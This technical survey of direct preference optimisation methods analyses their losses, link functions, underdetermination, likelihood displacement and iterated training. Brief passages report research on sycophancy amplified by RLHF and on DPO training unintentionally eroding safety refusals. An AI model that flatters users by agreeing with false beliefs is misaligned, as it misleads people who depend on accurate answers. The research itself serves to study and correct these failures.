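All four policies fit the annotators' choices perfectly, since the logistic curve turns each margin into a probability of 0.80. f-DPO does not preserve DPO's optimal policy, which Kim and colleagues consider a flaw. But the method is meant to change the optimal policy, because each policy is the exact solution to a different problem.

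Wang and colleagues wanted more varied output. On Anthropic's dialogue data, switching a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters from the KL penalty to forward KL raised the entropy of its output from 12.25 to 13.01, but lowered its accuracy from 67.2 to 54.3 per cent. Both penalties allow the same choice probabilities, so the population minimisers cannot explain the drop in accuracy, which must come from training or from the limits of the model.

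The method requires f′ to fall without limit as ρ approaches zero. The χ² penalty on its own, f(ρ) = ½(ρ − 1)², does not meet this requirement. In the two-response example with β at 0.1, its margin is 0.1 times the difference between the two ratios. That difference cannot exceed 2, so the margin cannot exceed 0.2, which corresponds to a 55 per cent majority. No policy can therefore match the annotators' 80 per cent majority.

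Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a KL term to remove this obstacle. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), is DPO with ρ + ln ρ in place of ln ρ. The added ρ term matters most for responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose one response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's output, its fitted reward is 1 higher than every other response's, and β is 0.1. DPO's best policy produces this response 69 per cent of the time, compared with 0.09 per cent for χPO's.

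χPO misses out on some reward if the estimated reward is right, but DPO has built its policy on an error if the estimate is wrong because it came from a handful of comparisons. Huang and colleagues measure this risk by a policy's coverage coefficient, the average of ρ over its own responses. The coefficient is about 4,700 for the DPO policy in the example and 1.01 for the χPO policy. The average reward error under a policy can be as large as the root-mean-square error under the reference policy times the square root of this coefficient. That square root is nearly 70 for DPO here.

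χPO provably competes with any policy that the data cover well, whereas the known guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy the model could represent. The proof for χPO assumes that Bradley–Terry holds and that rewards are bounded, so its guarantee does not apply when the choice model is wrong.

A policy can also be the exact solution to its optimization problem and still not do what a developer wanted. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a developer who wants a policy to produce responses in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, DPO with β at 1 raises A to 80 per cent, as desired. But if the reference policy already produces A 80 per cent of the time, DPO still multiplies the odds of A by four, and A rises to 94 per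 cent.

Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this conflict affects every loss that compares an increasing function of ρ for two responses, including DPO, IPO, SLiC and f-DPO. Such a loss cannot improve the policy where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference was ideal. Whether this is a defect depends on the aim, since the KL-penalised objective is meant to reweight the reference policy, not replace it.

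### Log loss and separability

In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, DPO's log ratio comes from using log loss for the policy penalty. Log loss is separable, meaning the loss when response y occurs depends only on the probability reported for y. Their Theorem 5.1 states that with more than two responses, log loss is the only separable proper loss, up to multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant.

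The squared loss (1 − q)², where q is the reported probability of the response that occurs, can be lower on average for false probabilities than for the true ones. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, reporting them gives an expected loss of 0.324, but reporting 2/3, 1/3 and 0 lowers it to 0.300.

If an honest report is best, then pℓ′(p) must have the same value for every response. Otherwise, shifting probability from one response to another would improve on the honest report. With three responses, we can hold the first probability fixed and vary the split between the other two. The first response's value of pℓ′(p) doesn't change, so the common value doesn't either. Therefore pℓ′(p) is constant and ℓ is a logarithm. With two responses, the argument fails because fixing one probability also fixes the other.

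Zhou and colleagues state the theorem for a loss that is proper at a single target distribution, but this claim is too strong. If three responses each have a probability of one third, reporting the true probabilities also minimises the separable squared loss. The theorem requires the loss to be proper at every distribution, as their proof assumes.

The theorem also restricts preference losses less than it seems to, because a proper loss that is not separable can still give a separable margin. Brier's full squared loss for several outcomes is one example. Up to a constant, it is −2q for the response that occurs, where q is that response's probability, plus the sum of all the squared probabilities. That sum is the same whichever response occurs, so it cancels from the margin and leaves a difference of two probabilities. The same approach works for any smooth score s that strictly increases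 with a response's own probability. The loss −s(q) for the response that occurs becomes proper when we add the sum of q s(q) − S(q) over all responses, where S is a function with slope s.

f-DPO and χPO fall outside the framework because they define the implicit reward differently. Zhou and colleagues define it as a function of the policy minus the same function of the reference policy, while f-DPO uses a function of the ratio between the two policies. Only the logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, so the two approaches coincide only for the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues describe the gap as an open problem.

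Their argument from successive rounds of training doesn't count against f-DPO, because every f-divergence is lowest when the reference policy equals the policy itself. The other divergences are excluded only by the further requirement that the penalty come from an expected loss, averaged over the policy's responses. f-DPO doesn't need to meet that requirement, because the penalised objective it solves already justifies it.

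### Scores without a reference policy

Other methods start from a score, and an optimisation problem that justifies it can nearly always be found afterwards. Suppose the score s(y) strictly increases with π(y), falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero, and otherwise depends only on fixed features of the response, such as its length. If the penalty's slope in π(y) is s(y), the argument about moving a small amount of probability shows that, at the policy that maximises average reward minus this penalty, each response's reward equals s(y) plus a constant. The existence of an optimisation problem is therefore little reason to favour a method, and we have to examine the penalty itself.

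SimPO's score is (β/|y|) log π(y), where |y| is the number of tokens. With the margin term at zero, its population minimiser maximises the average reward minus the average of

β(log π(y) − 1)/|y|.

If all responses have the same length, this is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and no term keeps the policy near its starting point. If lengths differ and all rewards are equal, the best policy gives every response the same average probability per token.

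*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual motivation for SimPO's score, that it ranks responses in the same order as the model's likelihood during generation. This is true of likelihood per token, but not always of the likelihood of a whole response. Suppose a 10-token response has a probability of 10⁻³ and a 100-token response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Their geometric mean probabilities per token are 0.50 and 0.63, so SimPO scores the long one higher, although the model generates the short one 10¹⁷ times as often.

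The practical case for dividing by length is stronger. *SimPO* (2024) reports that without this division, the model's scores rose strongly with length and it tended to write longer responses. It also scored the preferred response below the rejected one when the preferred response was shorter.

Lemma 5.4 of Zhou and colleagues includes the theoretical rationale, their geometric mean of the token probabilities. The lemma also covers the Itakura–Saito divergence, which leads to the harmonic mean. They write its logarithm as log π(y) plus a positive amount per token and connect this to a length correction by Park and colleagues. But the amount may differ between responses, and any average of two or more unequal token probabilities can be written this way.

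Neither result explains why a typical token probability should replace the probability of a whole response. These typical probabilities do not add up to one over all responses, so they are not a policy. The penalty given above supports SimPO's score more directly, but it does not explain why anyone would want that penalty.

Dividing by length also changes how far a given majority moves the policy. Suppose A and B are both 100 tokens long and β is 2. With no margin term, fitting an 80 per cent majority for A requires A's average probability per token to be twice B's. The policy then produces A 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as often as B.

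ORPO replaces the log probability with the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is the probability of a whole response, the matching penalty rewards entropy in whether each response occurs, taken separately. Zhou and colleagues include this version in their framework as "binary entropy". But a whole response of any length has a tiny probability, so its odds and probability are almost equal. The change matters because ORPO also normalises by length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) notes, and per-token probabilities can be close to one.

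*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the logarithm with a parameter α. Zhou and colleagues write its score as (1 − p^(−α))/α, which approaches ln p as α approaches zero. This score is also f′ for one of Wang and colleagues' divergences, with p in place of ρ, so when p is the probability of a whole response, the policy is penalized for departing from a uniform distribution. Zhou and colleagues warn that AlphaPO can break properness, but this applies to its score as a separable loss, and adding a shared term restores properness without changing any margin.

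For a comparison, let the chosen response's probability per token be 0.8, apply each score to that probability with β at 1, and ask where the rejected response must end up to give a margin of ln 4:

| Score | Formula | Rejected response's probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | ln p | 0.20 |
| AlphaPO, α = 1 | 1 − 1/p | 0.38 |
| ORPO | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.50 |

*ORPO* (2024) uses the odds ratio, arguing that a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response's tokens too much while the model is still learning the task. Gupta and colleagues likewise present α as a way to control how far probabilities move, and they report a relative improvement of 7 to 10 per cent over SimPO for two instruction-tuned models.

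### Added supervised terms

ORPO and several variants of DPO add a loss term that trains the model on the chosen responses as ordinary examples. This term has its own minimum, so the combined loss generally has a different minimum from the preference loss alone.

In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, the reference probabilities are equal and 80 per cent of annotators choose A. With β now at 0.1, DPO alone makes A almost certain. The supervised term alone, −ln π(chosen), gives A a probability of 80 per cent, as RRHF does. Minimising the sum of the two losses with equal weights gives 83 per cent. DPO's margin is then only 0.156, which corresponds to a majority of 54 per cent on the logistic curve. This policy may be more sensible than the one from DPO alone, but its implicit reward no longer encodes the annotators' choices, and the policy does not maximise the KL-penalised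 objective for their rewards.

Some researchers use responses from the reference policy for the supervised term instead. That term is lowest when the two policies are equal, so it works as a second penalty for moving away from the reference. Earlier papers proved that this gives the same kind of protection against poor coverage as χPO if the set of policies the model can represent is convex. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without convexity, and the set of policies a language model can represent is not convex.

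### What comparisons leave open

A larger problem arises when there are more than two possible responses. Comparing A and B constrains the ratio of their probabilities but not their sum, so a language model can give the remaining probability to any of countless other responses.

Let C be a third response that nobody has compared with anything. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.10 each and C a probability of 0.80. With β at 1 and 80 per cent of annotators choosing A over B, any policy that produces A four times as often as B fits perfectly:

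| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Expected DPO loss | Implied share choosing C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 14% |
| 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.500 | 33% |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 75% |

In the last row, the response that most annotators chose has lost more than half its probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. Each row is the correct KL-penalised policy for some reward of C, but the data contain no information about that reward. In ordinary RLHF, the data don't determine the reward model's value for C either, but once that value is set, the objective has a single solution. In DPO, the value depends on the policy that training ends with.

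A different penalty doesn't solve this. In f-DPO and χPO, lowering both probabilities by the same factor does change the margin, but a single pair still gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities.

The theory behind DPO therefore requires comparisons that connect every response the policy might produce, and a policy that can take any form. Hu and colleagues prove that the correspondence between rewards and policies no longer strictly holds once early stopping, weight decay or a similar constraint limits what the policy can learn. The policy that best fits the choices within those limits may not be the one with the best penalised reward.

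### When both responses lose probability

Underdetermination means that the loss permits such a fall, but whether it happens depends on how the model is parameterized. If a policy had one adjustable number per response, gradient descent from the reference would raise A's number, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. The policy would end in the middle row of the table, with A more probable than before. In a real language model the responses share parameters, so updating them for A and B also affects C.

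Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. They produced it by training each model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-word answers. They first trained each model on the preferred answer and then applied DPO.

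The probability of the preferred word dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement catastrophic. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call this kind benign.

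Their explanation is that a model represents each word as a vector, and DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. As a simplified example, suppose three words lie on a line from refusal to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, which points towards agreement. If the starting probabilities of "Never", "No" and "Yes" are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, moving the state one unit in that direction changes them to 0.003, 0.13 and 0.86. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely word.

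The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

A score for each pair helps find those responsible for the loss of refusals. It is the inner product of the model's internal vectors summed over each response, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term.

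Similar displacement occurred in the single-word experiments when IPO replaced DPO. The two losses apply different link functions to the same log ratios, so a better model of how people choose would not have helped.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *3D-Properties*. DPO's loss is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the chosen response's. They argue that training therefore ends up mostly suppressing rejected responses. In their toy model, with 4 prompts and 10 responses, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it to responses outside the data.

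But the ratio of slopes is a weak explanation because it depends on the scale used to measure them. With respect to the log probabilities of the two responses, the slopes of the DPO loss are equal in size and opposite in sign at every step. The toy model is a small neural network whose responses share parameters, and this sharing can cause the later decline without any imbalance in the loss.

### Fixing the overall level

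Guo and colleagues trace underdetermination to one part of DPO's loss. Since ln σ(z) − ln σ(−z) equals z, the expected loss for a pair can be written as

−(η − ½)z − ½[ln σ(z) + ln σ(−z)].

Only the first part depends on the annotators' choices. Averaged over all pairs, it raises the log probability of each response in proportion to its average win rate minus one half. The second part is lowest at a margin of zero, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

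In practice, DPO computes both parts only on labelled pairs, where adding the same amount to both log probabilities does not change the loss. But the second part needs no labels, so it can be computed on all pairs of responses. Guo and colleagues prove that if the resulting loss has a minimum, that minimum determines the overall level of the log probabilities. All responses without labels then have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Responses with an above-average record have a higher ratio, and those with a below-average record have a lower one.

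There are too many pairs of responses to go through, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all unlabelled responses as a single combined response. The probability of this combined response is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In a language model, that is close to one both before and after training, so the combined response's implicit reward stays near zero and serves as a fixed point of comparison for the labelled responses' rewards.

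On Anthropic's dialogue data, responses grew much longer and the win rate fell during DPO training, while length and win rate both stayed steady under PRO. With a Mistral model and the best β for each method, the version of PRO for pairwise data had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4 per cent for DPO.

The remedy makes the choice model less accurate. In one version, PRO amounts to ordinary DPO with a made-up tie between each labelled response and the combined unlabelled one. If A and B together get half the weight in the earlier example and C gets the other half, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.135, 0.073 and 0.793. A has gained and B has lost, as they should. But the margin between them is now 0.61 instead of 1.386, so the logistic curve gives A a 65 per cent share when 80 per cent of annotators chose it.

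## What goes wrong when the assumed choice model is false?

A policy can misrepresent the preferences in its training data because of the loss or because of the annotators. Order-only losses, such as the hinge loss, discard the strength of people's preferences even with unlimited data, whoever the annotators are. DPO's loss assumes that annotators' choice probabilities follow a logistic curve, but real annotators may follow a different curve or none.

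For a single pair of responses, a wrong link changes only the size of the reward gap. Suppose the true link is linear, and each unit of utility difference adds 24 percentage points to the share of annotators choosing the better response, starting from 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives 74 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent. DPO fits these shares with margins of 1.05 and 3.89. The logistic curve converts both margins back into the correct shares, so DPO gets the order and the choice probabilities right.

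The reward gaps are still wrong, which matters when the two pairs belong to different prompts. One utility gap is twice the other, but its reward gap is 3.7 times as large. With β at 1, DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.8 on one prompt and by 49 on the other. With the true utilities as rewards, these factors would be 2.7 and 7.4.

### Three responses force a compromise

Suppose three responses to the same prompt have utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. On the same straight line, 74 per cent of people choose A over B, 74 per cent choose B over C, and 98 per cent choose A over C. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) show that choice probabilities minus one half are differences in reward if they add up along any chain of comparisons. These do, since 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. Bradley–Terry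 instead requires the log odds to add up, and they don't. The log odds for A over B and B over C sum to 2.09, but the log odds for A over C are 3.89.

DPO therefore has to compromise. If all three pairs are equally common, each response's predicted number of wins must again equal its actual number. The data treat A and C symmetrically, so B sits halfway between them, and the gap g between neighbours must satisfy

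σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.74 + 0.98.

The solution is g ≈ 1.31. Other mixtures of pairs give other compromises. The table assumes unlimited data, β = 1 and a reference policy that produces all three responses equally often.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Margin A–B | Margin B–C | Policy's odds of A against C | Predicted shares for A–B, B–C and A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C equally | 1.05 | 1.05 | 8.1 | 74%, 74%, 89% |
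| All three equally | 1.31 | 1.31 | 13.8 | 79%, 79%, 93% |
| Nearly all A–C, with a few of both others | 1.95 | 1.95 | 49 | 88%, 88%, 98% |
| A–B and A–C | 1.05 | 2.85 | 49 | 74%, 95%, 98% |
| B–C and A–C | 2.85 | 1.05 | 49 | 95%, 74%, 98% |

Every row has the same annotators with the same utilities, which would give odds of 7.4. Only the choice of pairs differs. If Bradley–Terry were true, every row would give the same policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this invariance fragile because it depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

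DPO orders the responses correctly in all five rows. In the first three it also keeps A, B and C evenly spaced, so changing the mixture of pairs has the same effect as changing β. This kind of error is harmless in the setting of *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025), where a developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference, on average over prompts, and adjusts β to meet that limit. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number then leaves the policy unchanged, so the first three rows give the same policy.

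The last two rows are different because no value of β can make gaps of 1.05 and 2.85 equal. A fixed limit also doesn't help if annotators compared neighbours on some prompts and extremes on others, because the rewards for those prompts then have different scales while β is the same for all of them.

A wrong link also does little harm when majorities are small, because every smooth link is nearly straight around one half. If each unit of utility adds only 5 percentage points, the majorities are 55 per cent for each neighbouring pair and 60 per cent for A against C. The log odds of the neighbouring pairs add up to 0.401, and the actual log odds of A against C are 0.405. Confusing the normal curve with the logistic one does little harm even for larger majorities. If annotators follow Thurstone's model and both neighbouring majorities are 80 per cent, DPO's odds of A against C range only from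 16 to 21, depending on which pairs are in the training data.

The hinge loss fails differently, because it can exaggerate weak preferences. With all three pairs equally common and majorities of 74, 74 and 98 per cent, its best margins are 1, 1 and 2, which happen to match the true utilities. If the majorities are instead 51, 51 and 52 per cent, the hinge loss places A one unit above C, so the policy produces A 2.7 times as often as C, while DPO would produce it 1.08 times as often. The hinge loss also doesn't determine B's position, since every point from a tie with A to a tie with C gives the same loss. Absolute error has no finite best margins, so in either population the policy moves towards producing only A.

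### When the order survives

In the three-response example, a wrong link never changed the order of the responses. Chen and colleagues' results help explain how far this holds. They study IPO when both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution μ. IPO then ranks responses by their average win rate against responses drawn from μ.

DPO gives the same ranking under this kind of sampling because its predicted win rates match the actual ones. The size of a gap may differ between IPO and DPO, but its direction is the same.

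Chen and colleagues prove that IPO preserves the order for every μ if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If response A ranks above response B, then A is preferred over any other response at least as often as B is, and so also on average. Since any link function implies strong stochastic transitivity, DPO's use of the wrong link cannot reverse the order either, provided the two responses in each pair are independent draws.

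That proviso matters. Take four responses on IPO's straight line, with utilities of 0.49, 0.44, 0.22 and 0 for A, B, C and D. A is slightly better than B, and 55 per cent of annotators would choose it. But suppose they compare only three pairs:

- A against C, where 77 per cent choose A
- C against D, where 72 per cent choose C
- B against D, where 94 per cent choose B

Bradley–Terry fits all three pairs perfectly. It puts A's reward 1.21 + 0.94 = 2.15 above D's and B's 2.75 above D's. DPO therefore ranks B above A and predicts that only 35 per cent would choose A. The logistic curve turns one large majority into a bigger reward gap than two moderate ones combined, even when they cover the same distance in utility. A developer could not detect the mistake from these records, because the model's predictions match every comparison in them.

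If no link function describes annotators' choices, a loss can fail to recover their preference order even when the responses are drawn independently. Suppose 60 per cent choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 99 per cent choose B over C. If all three responses are equally common in the data, the average win rates are 0.57 for A and 0.63 for B, so IPO and DPO both rank B first, even though a majority prefers A in each of its comparisons. DPO predicts that 57 per cent choose B over A, but 60 per cent actually choose A.

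B leads because it beats C so often. If C makes up less than about 20 per cent of the sampled responses, and A and B share the rest equally, A comes first. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always ranks a response first when it beats every other. For any given set of preferences, some distribution does so, but finding it requires knowing something about those preferences. For some consistent rankings, no distribution that includes every response recovers the whole order.

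Sampling also affects the size of IPO's gaps when Bradley–Terry is true. With majorities of 80, 80 and 94 per cent, the difference between A's and B's average win rates is 0.247 when all three responses are equally common. It rises to 0.284 when C's share falls to 10 per cent, because C loses heavily to both, so comparisons with C do little to separate A from B. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, if preferences are strongly transitive and two responses meet a further condition on how they fare against the others, sampling good responses more often widens the gap between those two. The order stays the same, but the policy becomes more concentrated.

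### A reward gap with the opposite sign

Developers may care more about a general tendency, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), than about the order of individual responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines when annotators' preferences lead to rewards that favour agreement. It measures bias by pairing agreeing responses with correcting ones and averaging the log odds that annotators choose the agreeing response. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average equals the difference between the two groups' mean rewards.

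If Bradley–Terry fails, the two numbers can have opposite signs. In Shapira and colleagues' counterexample, responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The reference policy produces them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The shares choosing the agreeing response are:

| Agreeing response | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b | 35.6% | 98.0% |

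The average log odds are +0.316, which suggests a bias towards agreement. But the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit all the comparisons average 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses. With β = 1, the best policy for those rewards would reduce the share of agreeing responses from 60 to 58 per cent.

Weighted by how often each pair occurs, annotators choose the agreeing response in only 48 per cent of these comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces that share exactly because it makes predicted and actual wins equal, so it would be too strong to say that the fit reverses what annotators prefer. The average log odds are positive because of one lopsided pair, b against d. If 90 per cent chose b there instead of 98, the average would be slightly negative too. The counterexample shows that two reasonable measures of bias, the win rate and the average log odds, can disagree, and that the fitted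 reward follows the win rate here.

The preferences also form a cycle, since most annotators choose b over d, d over c, and c over b. No link function fits a cycle, so replacing the one in Bradley–Terry would not fix the model.

Shapira and colleagues also show when the sign is safe. Suppose all actual and predicted choice probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average. A positive bias then guarantees a positive reward gap if it exceeds

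ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, roughly the log odds of a 56 per cent majority. In the counterexample, the average error is 17 points and one share is 98 per cent, so the threshold is nearly 9.

Even when the choice model is correct, the mean reward gap can favour the type of response that the majority rejects. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds and every correcting response has a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of −11.5. Annotators choose the agreeing response 66 per cent of the time, but the mean reward of agreeing responses is −0.25. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity.

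The experiments used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This supports the claim that reward gaps lead to changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the gaps came from the annotators or from a poorly fitted reward model. The two groups of responses were also generated with different instructions, so differences in style may explain part of the gaps.

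### Nearly unanimous preferences

The logistic curve is most fragile where nearly all annotators agree. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a pair that annotators never compare, so the model must infer its choice probability from two other pairs. Suppose 99 per cent choose A over C and 2 per cent choose C over B. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A against B are 99 × 2/98, or about two to one, so 67 per cent should choose A.

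A small error in the learned share for A over C can change the prediction for A over B substantially. If the learned share is 98.01 per cent, the prediction falls to 50 per cent, and if it is 99.99 per cent, the prediction rises to 99.5 per cent. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96 per cent for the last figure, but their formula gives 99.5.) At 97 per cent, the prediction is 40 per cent, which reverses the predicted order of A and B. Errors of this size are hard to avoid, since even with 100 votes on a pair, the standard error is one percentage point when the true share is 99 per cent.

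The choice of link matters just as much here. From the same shares of 99 and 2 per cent, Thurstone's model predicts that 61 per cent choose A over B, and IPO's linear link predicts 51 per cent.

A small rate of careless answers can also have a large effect on DPO's prediction for a pair that nobody compared, even though it barely changes the fit to the recorded pairs. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry but click the wrong response 1 per cent of the time. If 99.99 per cent truly prefer A to C and 1.02 per cent prefer C to B, the records show 99 and 2 per cent. DPO then predicts that 67 per cent prefer A to B, when in fact 99 per cent do.

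Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth link that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. For Bradley–Terry, they calculate that if all pairs of values for the two known shares are equally likely, the predicted share changes more than twice as fast as one of them in 7.4 per cent of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 per cent.

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest preferences. IPO weakens them. Its predictions are linear, so a change of one percentage point in a known share changes the prediction by one percentage point, but the predicted probabilities can also fall below 0 or above 1. Xu and Kankanhalli also suggest longer rankings, because the Plackett–Luce model has smaller sensitive regions than Bradley–Terry. But those regions concern the probabilities of whole rankings.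 For a choice between two responses, both models use the same utilities and formula.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal was preferred to a second in 99 per cent of the comparisons between them. The share of comparisons in which the second was preferred to the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100 per cent, and the first and third were never compared. They asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the answers from almost never naming an animal to almost always naming it, but not all of these jumps occurred where the theory predicted.

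The value of β may explain some of the discrepancy, because the experiment measured the policy's answers, not its implied choice probabilities. With β at 0.1, a 60 per cent majority multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Starting from even odds, the policy would name the preferred animal 98 per cent of the time. A shift from 40 to 60 per cent support would therefore look like a complete reversal even without any unusual sensitivity.

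### Policies that cannot express the rewards

Such compromises can also arise when the choice model is true. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) assumes that annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly and that data are unlimited, but that the policy cannot take every form. DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy, so limiting the policies also limits the rewards. If the true rewards are outside this limited set, DPO finds the rewards within it that minimize the KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. The same weighting explains why the mixture of pairs mattered in the three-response example, where the limit came from the link rather than the policy.

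Their own example also has three responses, called here the best, the middle and the worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst responses are in the ratio

e^(−θ) : e^θ : 1.

Lowering θ makes the best response more common and the middle one rarer, and raising it does the opposite. No value of θ makes both more common than the worst response, although both have higher true rewards.

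Suppose annotators compare only the middle response with the worst. The middle one wins 73 per cent of the time, and DPO matches this by raising θ. That also suppresses the best response, which appears in none of these comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, using an approximation, but this policy is simple enough to work out exactly at β = 1:

| Method and comparisons | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
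|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, middle–worst only | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, best–middle only | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, best–worst only | 87% | 2% | 12% | 1.75 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO reverses the order of the top two and leaves the policy worse than the one it started from. RLHF avoids this if its separate reward model is accurate. Its policy has the same limits as DPO's, but RLHF finds the best policy within those limits for the KL-penalised objective, which is the reference policy if nothing else is better. When most comparisons are between the best and worst responses, DPO achieves a higher average reward than RLHF, but only because it moves the policy further from the reference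 than the penalty justifies.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward. It restricts the offsets to changes in reward that would not affect RLHF's choice of policy when β is large. In the example, the best and middle responses must therefore have the same offset. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 reproduces the true rewards exactly, so fitting the data no longer requires a compromise. The comparisons must still connect all three responses. If annotators compare only the middle and worst ones, the offsets can account for the whole majority and leave θ undetermined.

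Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25 per cent correctly before preference training, 27 per cent after DPO, 32 per cent after IPO and 39 per cent after AuxDPO. The improvement fits their theory but doesn't confirm it. AuxDPO gives each response in the training data its own offset, and these offsets might improve the model simply by absorbing unusual records.

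### Errors over several rounds

Developers often train in rounds, collecting each new set of preferences on responses from the current policy. The policy then influences which pairs annotators see, so the dependence on sampling feeds back into training. Chen and colleagues describe this process with two parameters, λ and α. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is a mixture, on the log scale, of the current policy with weight α and a fixed policy with weight 1 − α.

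Annotators may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, such cycles can arise when people judge options on three features and choose whichever is better on two of them. If all three responses are equally common, their average win rates are equal, and one round of IPO or DPO leaves a uniform reference policy unchanged.

A small imbalance can grow over several rounds. If the policy produces slightly too much A, the win rate of C rises, because C beats A. The next policy produces more C, which helps B, and B's rise helps A. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that, with a fixed reference policy and all responses sampled from the current policy, IPO keeps oscillating when τ is below about 0.10, and DPO when β is below about 0.38. Drawing half the responses from a fixed, uniform source halves both thresholds. If the reference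 is always the current policy, both methods oscillate at every value of τ or β.

Repeated training can also make a policy collapse onto one response even when the choice model is true. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, 80 per cent choose A over B, and β is 1. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, DPO multiplies the odds of A by four every round, or by about a million over ten rounds. If the next reference is instead a geometric mixture, with weight 0.9 on the current policy and 0.1 on the original reference, the odds settle at the value a single round of DPO would give with β at 0.1.

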